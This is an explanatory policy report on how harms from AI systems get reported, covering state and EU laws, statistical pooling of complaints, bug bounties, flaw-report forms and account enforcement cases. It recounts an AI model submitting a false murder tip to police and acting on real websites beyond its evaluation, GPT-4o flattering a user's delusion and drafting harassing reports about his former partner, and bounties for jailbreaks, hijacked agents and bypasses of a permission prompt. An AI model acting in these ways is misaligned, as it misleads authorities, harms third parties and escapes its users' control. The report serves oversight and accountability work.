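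At a state hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research group, thought it far from clear whether the breach triggered any of the existing reporting laws. The clause on deception probably fits best because it requires no injury, but someone would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators, not through SB 53.

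OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

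The yearly review of SB 53's definitions is unlikely to widen the reporting duty. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department reviews which models and developers the law should cover, but its list doesn't include the definition of an incident. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, concludes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

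### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires reports of critical safety incidents and, from 2028, yearly independent audits of large developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audit requirement as the first in a state law. A shorter reporting deadline helps the authorities respond to a disaster, but it doesn't help people whose cases don't qualify as critical safety incidents.

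The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident", which includes the death of one person, serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

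If the software that rejected Dana systematically played down women's experience, the discrimination might count as a serious incident in Europe, though one missing job probably would not. The developer would first have to learn about the pattern. The code suggests that developers look for incidents in media reports, social media and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report to them. A developer could therefore find a database entry even if it never responds in public.

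The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. The vendor would normally report incidents with these systems to a national authority. An amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date applies to hiring software. The Act also lets people complain to an authority themselves, through a separate procedure from incident reporting.

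### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Sometimes the affected party can't report an incident because it doesn't know one has happened. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police learned what had happened only about two months later and called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

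Anthropic published its account on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal. Anthropic says it also changed how it tests its models by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The false tip injured nobody, so it would not have met SB 53's definition. The police had an obvious interest in knowing that an AI system had invented information about a murder. Even a good reporting form would not have helped them in July, because they depended on Anthropic to find the error and tell them.

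### Turning many reports into evidence

A hundred complaints about the same hiring software might reveal a bias that Dana's summary can't reveal by itself. In a 2026 paper, Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting" to find such patterns. People report their experiences with one specified AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and a pattern in them leads to some action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a charity or a government agency.

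News databases cannot easily do this, because they mix events from every kind of AI system. One entry documents misuse by the New Orleans police, who used facial-recognition software despite a ban. That entry does little to help estimate how often the software misidentifies people.

Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems outside AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond. That is more than Dana gets from California's form, but the bureau's system focuses on settling each complaint, and the researchers know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together. In contrast, officials analyse reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) together to find side effects that occur unusually often, even though one report can't prove that a vaccine caused an illness.

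The researchers know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They suggest that X (formerly Twitter) served as a rough substitute in April 2025, when likes and reposts made complaints about the sycophantic GPT-4o update impossible to miss. That is plausible, but the sycophancy affected many users, who could post funny screenshots of it. Complaints about a fault that affects a few job applicants, who never see the output, are unlikely to spread in the same way.

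### The statistical test

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out how to test whether an AI system harms one group more than others. The administrator has to know what share of all the people exposed to the system belongs to each group. It then compares that share with the group's share of the reports:

over-representation = group's share of reports ÷ group's share of people exposed

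Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who checks after each one has many chances to mistake a random cluster for a real problem. The test therefore flags a group only when its count exceeds the expected number by a safety margin. The margin grows more slowly than the number of reports, so a real excess eventually passes it. Testing many groups at once also makes false alarms more likely, so the researchers raise the threshold to compensate.

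Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs through the same software, and 2,000 of them are over 50. The harm is a summary that omits a relevant job. In the following invented scenarios, only people who were harmed send reports.

| Scenario | Group | People harmed | Share of them who report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm differs | Over 50 | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 10% | 20 |
| | Younger | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 10% | 40 |
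| Reporting differs | Over 50 | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 20% | 20 |
| | Younger | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 10% | 40 |
| Harm is hidden | Over 50 | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 5% | 10 |
| | Younger | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 10% | 40 |

When the rate of harm differs by age, people over 50 account for 20% of applicants but a third of the reports, so they are over-represented by a factor of 1.67. This equals their true relative risk, because 10% of them suffered the harm, compared with 6% of all applicants.

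Sixty reports would still be too few. With two groups and at most a 10% chance of a false alarm, the strict version of the researchers' simplest test would flag the older group's share only after it had stayed at one third for about 220 reports.

### When groups report at different rates

The table also shows the main objection to the method. If the software treats both groups equally but one group reports problems more often, the administrator still receives the same 20 and 40 reports. Older applicants may report more because they have more free time, or because a campaign group told them about the form. People can also send false reports, and a coordinated group could flood the system with them.

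Dai and colleagues reply that the administrator doesn't need to know the exact reporting rates, only a limit on how far they differ. For each group, it considers the number of reports per case of real harm. If that ratio for the older applicants is at most *b* times the ratio for everyone, then:

relative risk ≥ over-representation ÷ *b*

In the researchers' example, a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, so the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. With the same limit, the older applicants' risk is at least 1.67 ÷ 1.25, or about 1.33, times the average. To attribute the whole difference to reporting, someone would have to argue that harmed applicants over 50 are twice as likely to report as younger ones, as in the second scenario. People who know the applicants can debate whether that is realistic.

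This caution slows the test. To conclude that older applicants face a higher risk even after allowing for 25% over-reporting, the administrator needs about 580 reports instead of 220. The 25% limit is also an assumption, because the administrator can't tell from the reports alone how many harmed people stayed silent. That would take other evidence, such as a check on a random sample of summaries.

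The formula is better at avoiding false accusations against the developer than at detecting harm to people who rarely complain. In the "harm is hidden" scenario, older applicants suffer twice the rate of harm but are half as likely to report it. They send 10 of the 50 reports, which matches their share of applicants, so the test detects no disparity. This could easily happen in hiring, where many people don't know that an AI system summarised their application.

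False reports are manageable if the administrator can estimate how common they are. In the researchers' example, harmed members of a group report at twice the population's average rate, and unharmed members report at the average rate. If the group's share of reports is 1.5 times its share of the population, half of its members must have suffered the harm. A group's reports can therefore be evidence of a serious problem even if many of them are mistaken.

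### A trial on vaccine reports

The researchers tried the method on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and ran the test on the reports in the order they arrived. One version of the test, set to look for groups with more than twice their expected share, flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Published studies later confirmed that young men faced the highest risk.

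That is an impressive result from so few reports, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, VAERS includes mandatory reports from doctors and manufacturers, and they could use the government's vaccination figures to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

A developer of a general-purpose model rarely has figures like these. It may not know how many people over 50 have applied for jobs through software that uses its model, and an outside charity knows even less. The employer or the vendor can more easily count applicants, but it may not want to collect evidence that its own product discriminates.

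### Who would act on the pattern?

Even when a test is good, no one is obliged to act on its result. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a developer running its own reporting system could ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside organisation could publish them, but it can't change the model and may run out of money. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

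FairFare, a tool that collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, achieved more. According to Dai and colleagues, its statistics helped drivers organise and directly affected legislation. The drivers could show that their low pay was a pattern, and they could take the evidence to someone other than the company.

In another case the researchers describe, a hospital system studied clinicians' feedback on an AI tool that writes notes during appointments. The clinicians could see and correct the tool's mistakes, and the hospital could report recurring errors to the vendor and warn its staff. The reports came from the clinicians, although patients also have an interest in accurate notes.

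## Who can use bug bounties and flaw reports?

Some outsiders can expect a prompt reply from a developer, and even a payment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all run bug bounties, which mostly reward people who report security flaws. A hacker who found a way to read other people's ChatGPT conversations would probably qualify, but Dana and the mother in Utah who objected to ChatGPT's advice to her son would not.

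### From submission to payment

Anthropic published its current bounty rules in May 2026. A researcher submits a report through HackerOne, a platform that handles bounties for many companies. The report must cover one flaw, list the steps that reproduce it and include a working demonstration. Anthropic promises to acknowledge it within three business days. Staff then check whether the flaw is in scope, how serious it is and whether somebody reported it earlier. If they can't reproduce the flaw, they pay nothing, and if several people found it, only the first gets the reward. Anthropic promises to address confirmed flaws "to the extent feasible" and asks researchers not to publish anything until it agrees in writing.

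Payment usually depends on how serious the flaw is, and sometimes on how well the researcher describes it. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $30,000 for an excellent report of a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code, and $10,000 for a poor one. The bounty goes to the person who found the flaw, not to customers whose data leaked because of it.

Software companies adopted this system because they can't find all their own mistakes, and an outsider who finds one could exploit it instead of reporting it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) cites earlier research that found bounties bring in more reports, often for less than the cost of in-house security work. US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving reports of security flaws, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a process for them, according to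 *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026 (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, 2026), or about $7,900 per report.

Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI vendors, from model developers to makers of small apps. About 40% ran a bug bounty, but 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws.

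### What the four companies pay for

| Programme | Who can take part | Payment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Public | Up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Security flaws in OpenAI's products |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Public | Up to $7,500 | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, ways around account bans |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Public | $100 if the only result is a change to the documentation | Flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code |
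| Anthropic model safety bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Up to $35,000 | Techniques that defeat its filters against information on biological threats |
| Google AI bounty | Public | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or steal a model's parameters |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Public | $250 to $30,000, occasionally more | Security flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot |

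OpenAI raised its security payments in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex now earns up to $30,000, and only exceptional findings reach $100,000 before bonuses (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*). The top payment for safety is far lower, at $7,500 (Briefly, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). Google pays up to $20,000 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), or up to $30,000 with bonuses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

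The two AI-specific programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic pay for a narrow range of work. OpenAI launched its safety bounty in March 2026 for risks that are not conventional security flaws. One such risk is an attack in which an outsider's text takes over a user's AI agent, a program that acts on the user's behalf. OpenAI accepts a report of this kind of attack only if the attack works at least half the time.

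Anthropic and OpenAI accept only people with relevant experience into their bug bounties for model safety, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants look for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to give forbidden answers to a wide range of questions, and test them on a set of harmful biological questions. They may not publish what they find without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed the flaw. OpenAI ran a similar programme, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which took participants by application and invitation and paid up to $25,000.

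### Where false and harmful answers go

All four companies keep most complaints about a model's answers out of their public bounties, and they send them to different places.

Anthropic excludes harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and asks people to email reports of these to a separate address, with enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem. Google excluded hallucinations as early as 2023. It wants users to report bad answers with the feedback button inside the product, because the button also records the model version and the context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "model-wide safety training" (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*).

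Microsoft takes such reports through the same portal as security flaws, under the label "AI derived harm", but does not normally pay for them. Its early 2026 bounty for its workplace Copilot excluded content that appeared "inaccurate, factually incorrect, or offensive". OpenAI's safety bounty could cover a few harmful answers, because OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the researcher can point to specific steps that would fix it.

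Other vendors follow a similar pattern. Piao and colleagues found that the policies accepted reports about access to other people's data all nine times it came up, harmful or insecure output 10 times out of 22, and hallucination once out of seven. Bias is often excluded too, according to the FLARE-AI paper. Yet most of the 320 incidents that Piao and colleagues examined involving vendors in their sample concerned the content of answers, so the flaws that most often make the news are among those least likely to earn a reward.

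### The case for a narrow scope

Developers have a good reason to treat answers differently from ordinary bugs. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI explained that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". They are also hard to reproduce, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a fault appears with probability *p* on each independent try, then over *n* tries:

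chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 50 tries. A staff member who tries the question five times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 150 tries for a 95% chance. A fault that occurs half the time, the minimum under OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents, would appear within five tries about 97% of the time. The rarer fault can still do a lot of harm, because if 10,000 people ask the question, about 200 will get the dangerous answer.

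Another objection is cost. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to make a mistake, so paying for each mistake would attract an enormous number of reports. At $200 each, the lowest payment in OpenAI's 2024 rules, 100,000 reports would cost as much as Microsoft paid for all its bounties in a year.

Floods of reports are already a problem in ordinary software security. GitHub, which hosts software code, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a mass of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic may close AI-written reports that describe false or purely theoretical flaws. Too many reports of ordinary chatbot mistakes could delay a report about leaking medical records.

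These are convincing reasons not to pay for every bad answer, but a developer could still pay for evidence of a pattern, such as a model giving dangerous advice in 3 of 150 tries. The FLARE-AI paper describes an event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference where participants prepared statistically valid reports about a model and an independent panel settled disputes. In 2021, Twitter ran a bounty for finding bias in its image-cropping software.

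All four companies also accept single reports without paying for them, which is reasonable if somebody reads them. But OpenAI left nearly all of CCDH's test reports unanswered, and Anthropic sets no deadline for answering emails about its models' behaviour.

### A homework app gives dangerous advice

Leo, a hypothetical father, has a 12-year-old daughter who uses a homework app. While working on a biology project, she asks the app whether she can take more of her painkiller for a headache. It tells her that doubling the dose is safe. Leo sees the answer before she takes any more. He has a screenshot, and the app's help page names an OpenAI model. He wants to stop other children from getting the same advice.

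Leo could start with the app's vendor. Piao and colleagues found that makers of generative AI apps typically accept reports of security flaws but don't mention AI, so he may have only a general support address. If someone there understands the problem, the vendor could quickly instruct the model to refuse questions about doses. That change would protect the app's users, but not children using other products built on the same model.

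If Leo goes to OpenAI himself, the security bounty is the wrong place, because nobody broke into anything. The safety bounty seems a closer fit, since a double dose could directly harm a child, but it is for risks in OpenAI's own products, and Leo would have to suggest a specific fix without knowing whether the model or the vendor's instructions caused the fault. He can use OpenAI's public content form, but he has only a screenshot, not a link.

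He would face different obstacles with another developer's model. A homework app built on Google's Gemini might have no Google feedback button. With an Anthropic model, he could at least email the company and describe the problem in his own words. If Microsoft's Copilot had given the advice, he could use Microsoft's portal, but Microsoft tells bounty hunters to report flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI.

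Even if the report reaches the right team at OpenAI and everyone there takes it seriously, they will likely be unable to reproduce the bad answer. An employee might type the daughter's question into ChatGPT and get a sensible warning. To get the bad answer, the employee may need the exact model version, the vendor's hidden instructions and the girl's earlier messages. Leo doesn't have the first two and may not think to send the third.

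### Twelve forms compared

Experts run into some of the same difficulties. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run or proposed by developers, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. They found five problems:

- **Finding the right form.** Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, or which one to use for a particular flaw. It was often unclear whether they could stay anonymous. Only three systems allowed it.
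- **Knowing what counts.** Some forms accept only security flaws, while others also take incidents or risks that have not yet caused harm. They classify the same harm in different ways.
- **Giving useful details.** The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, of which between 4 and 20 were compulsory. Most asked for the model's name but not for details such as its version, which developers need, or whether the person used it through a website or another company's product.
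- **Telling everyone concerned.** Eight systems had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Reporters often had to fill in several forms.
- **Handling illegal evidence.** Possessing or sending an AI-generated image of child sexual abuse can be a crime, even for someone trying to report it. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance about this.

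The third problem would affect Leo most. A form that asked which app he used, and when, would give OpenAI a reason to contact the vendor for the missing details.

The experts who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted more information. The researchers tested their own form with security specialists who reported flaws they had already found. A parent with a screenshot may find the form much harder to use.

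### A common report, legal protection and a shared centre

FLARE-AI builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which involved many of the same people. That paper called for a standard flaw report, broader reporting programmes with legal protection for researchers, and better ways to pass reports to everyone affected.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe how coordinated reporting would work. A report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy the flaw violates. If the flaw concerned a model's answers, the reporter would also state how often those answers appeared. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to the developer, hosting services, app makers and others who might need to act. The center would tell the public later, so that attackers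 could not exploit a dangerous flaw before companies repaired it.

The legal protection is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Researchers may need one because terms of service can prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. Leo could break such a rule if he wrote a program to ask the homework app the same question 150 times. A safe harbour from OpenAI would not stop the app's vendor from closing his account.

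Developers have adopted parts of the proposal, some of them before it was made. OpenAI's 2024 rules already extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour. In its 2026 rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy, but it alone decides whether they acted in good faith, and the promise does not mention account bans. It is also unclear how far the promise protects someone who tests for harmful answers, which the policy puts out of scope. Among the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that did not.

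OpenAI's safety bounty widens the range of problems a developer will pay people to report, but it still excludes most harmful answers. FLARE-AI provides a standard report and does some of the work proposed for the centre. Users first indicate whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. They then fill in at least six fields and can download the report or send it to several organisations at once. Some of these organisations have committed to connecting their own systems to FLARE-AI.

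With this form, Leo would not have to find the right address. Because his daughter was not hurt, he would report a hazard, and he could send the report to OpenAI and a public database at the same time. The report would still lack the vendor's hidden instructions. The FLARE-AI researchers leave for future work the flaws that pass from one company's product to another's, and they have not yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

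### Did developers repair the flaws?

Bounty payments are weak evidence that a company fixes the flaws people report. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products by October 2025, but that total doesn't show how many flaws it fixed or how long the fixes took. The deadlines companies promise are mostly for communication. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three days, and under its 2024 rules, OpenAI aimed to let researchers publish within 90 days.

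Outside reports have led companies to release fixes for ordinary software much faster, according to research cited in the FLARE-AI paper. But Piao and colleagues describe an early case in which researchers told several companies about an attack that worked on their commercial language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

Anthropic gives a more recent example in its bounty rules. Its coding tool, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs commands, and researchers can report ways around that safeguard. Anthropic says it is working on a repair for the whole group of flaws, so it may close new reports about them as duplicates. It gives no completion date for this system change and does not say how much the reports influenced its decision.

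Most successful bounty reports probably lead to system changes, since the programmes mainly pay for flaws in the software around a model. Even Anthropic's model safety bounty tests separate filters, which the company can strengthen without retraining the model. Google's feedback button is meant to contribute to a model change, but a user who presses it cannot tell whether their report contributed to a later improvement.

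## Will a developer act against a customer who harms others?

Some people want a developer to stop a customer rather than repair its product, such as a woman whose former partner uses ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI's usage policy forbids harassment, so the company has grounds to suspend or ban him. But OpenAI has responded unevenly to reports about its customers. It suspended a toymaker within days of a consumer group's report, while a stalking victim who wrote to the company herself says she got no help for nearly five months, until her lawyers stepped in.

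### Whom the rules bind

Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms, which include its usage policy. In 2025 the policy barred "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and rating people by their social behaviour or personal traits, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Edelson PC filed for the stalking victim.

An application vendor accepts the developer's policy when it signs up to build on the model, and it must make its own users follow that policy. If one of them misuses the product, the developer can press the vendor to remove that person, or suspend the vendor, which cuts off everyone who depends on the product.

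The victim is not a party to any of these agreements. She can report a violation, but she normally can't enforce the contract herself.

Developers find violations through outside reports, human review and automated classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether a conversation breaks a rule. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister about a mass shooting and explained that OpenAI's automated system had detected the shooter's account. Human reviewers then decided whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police.

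Account actions range from a warning to a temporary suspension or a permanent ban. OpenAI runs a system to recognise banned users who try to open another account. The company decides separately whether to tell the police, so it can ban someone without reporting them.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a chatbot service has 10 million accounts, and the owners of 100 of them are seriously planning to hurt somebody. A classifier flags 90% of the dangerous accounts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and they assume a more accurate classifier than a real one is likely to be.

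share of flags that are correct = dangerous accounts flagged ÷ all accounts flagged

The classifier flags 90 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Harmless users so outnumber dangerous ones that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. The wrongly flagged users might include crime novelists, gamers and people venting after a bad day.

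A stricter classifier would not solve the problem. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless accounts but caught half of the dangerous ones, about one flag in 20 would be correct, and it would miss 50 dangerous people.

Now suppose outsiders also send in reports. They name the owners of 30 of the 100 dangerous accounts and, by mistake or out of spite, the owners of one in every 10,000 harmless accounts.

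| Evidence about an account | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Report naming the user | 30 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Both, if the two kinds of mistake are unrelated | 27 | 1 | 96% |
| Both, if wrongly flagged users are 20 times as likely to be wrongly reported | 27 | 20 | 57% |

Neither a classifier's flag nor a victim's report is strong evidence alone, but together they are much stronger because the classifier and the victim make different mistakes. The user's conversations give the classifier little information about what he does offline, while the victim knows what he does but usually hasn't read the conversations. The last row allows for some overlap in their mistakes, since a man in a bitter break-up may type violent things and also have an angry former partner who exaggerates. Even then, more than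 half of the accounts with both a flag and a report are dangerous.

A man who asks an AI model for a psychological analysis of his former girlfriend may be trying to understand the break-up. If she reports that he has sent the analysis to her parents and her employer, the request looks more like harassment. Her report gives the developer information that a classifier could not have found in the conversation alone.

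At the same error rates, about 700,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would be wrongly flagged. OpenAI could afford the staff to review those cases, but the police could not sensibly visit 700,000 people, so somebody has to choose which cases to refer to them.

### Doe v. OpenAI

The stalking victim, a San Francisco woman, sued OpenAI in April 2026 under the name Jane Doe. According to her complaint, her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, became convinced after months of using GPT-4o that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced this delusion and wrote dozens of reports about her in the style of a clinical assessment. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and gave her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

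Doe did not have his ChatGPT conversations when she sued. Her account relies on what he sent her, including emails between him and OpenAI on which he had secretly copied her. The complaint quotes those emails, so its account of them is easier to trust than her lawyers' conclusions about what OpenAI knew.

On about 28 August 2025, OpenAI told the man it was deactivating his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed. Later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding its decision and would consider no further appeals. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and apologised for the inconvenience. In the emails quoted in the complaint, OpenAI doesn't explain what the system had detected or why the company changed its mind.

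Doe's lawyers argue that the reviewer should have seen the danger, because the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But those conversations may not have existed at the time of the review, since the titles come from a screenshot that the man sent Doe on about 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. The second title may also be less sinister than it looks. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that it refers to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnea suffocates her fetus. Most flags are probably false alarms, so reversing one is not negligent in itself.

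OpenAI received more warnings after that. When his paid subscription did not come back right away, the man emailed the company a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. Staff answered him about the login problem and asked him to send a screen recording if it continued. He replied that it was a matter of "life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he could not read them.

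On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports and the people he had sent them to, and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied from its support address the next day, in a message signed only with a first name. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said it was carefully reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more.

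The banned user got an appeal, a decision, a reversal and an apology within about two days, while his alleged victim got one email and had no way to appeal. OpenAI's failure to follow up on her report is harder to defend than its decision in August, because by November it had an earlier flag, the man's own emails and a detailed complaint from a named person. The flag concerned weapons and her report concerned harassment, so neither directly confirmed the other, but together they were a good reason to review the account again. OpenAI may have done so without telling her, although her lawyers say the account remained active and unrestricted until April.

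The man's messages became threatening, according to the complaint. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release on 8 April because the state had been too slow to move him to a mental health facility. Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers the same day.

According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with its November reply to Doe, unless "the situation" means the man's release. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was reviewing her filing and had continued to improve how ChatGPT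 responds to signs of mental distress.

Doe wanted more than a suspension because OpenAI had already lifted one. Her lawyers at Edelson PC asked the court, in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), to make OpenAI keep the man off ChatGPT, tell her if he tried to return, warn other potential victims and the police of any threat, and hand over his conversations. OpenAI agreed to block the account but refused the other requests, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*.

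On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the man's conversations to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. OpenAI had already blocked the account, so the first part of the order mainly stopped the company from changing its mind again. The second part gave Doe a chance to find out what the man had written about her, after OpenAI had refused to share the conversations. It is unclear whether the court extended the suspension beyond 6 May.

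### A toymaker suspended within days

OpenAI reacted much faster in another case in November 2025, the month Doe sent her report. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had published tests of toys that use AI to talk to children. One was Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o. Kumma told testers where to find knives and how to light a match, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail.

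OpenAI's policy forbids customers from endangering or sexualising children. Within days, the company told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy took its toys off the market for a safety review.

Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month, and customers could again choose an OpenAI model for it. FoloToy said it had spent a week reviewing, testing and strengthening its safeguards, which is a short time to test a toy whose worst answers came only after long conversations. OpenAI announced no conditions for the return, so most of the public evidence of what improved comes from FoloToy itself.

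PIRG had advantages that Doe lacked. It could name the product and the model, repeat its tests, and publish embarrassing transcripts just before Christmas. The contrast fits tentative evidence in Richards and colleagues' study that organisations get more of a response than individuals do. OpenAI also had little to lose by suspending a small toymaker, and it did not have to weigh a stranger's accusation against a user's privacy.

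Suspending a vendor's account can work well even when the suspension is brief. FoloToy couldn't sell its talking bear, Kumma, without a model, so it had a strong reason to make changes that would protect every child who had one. OpenAI could have reached the same result more slowly by retraining GPT-4o, but a toy for small children needs tighter limits than a chatbot for adults, and the toymaker is better placed to set them.

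### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

The company had acted on an automated flag followed by human review. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that it banned her in June 2025 for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities". Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. Edelson PC, which represents Doe, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that some of the employees wanted to contact the police but the company's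 leaders overruled them.

OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In her letter, O'Leary says the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". A ban required only that the user had broken a rule, so OpenAI could ban someone it considered dangerous without reporting them to the police.

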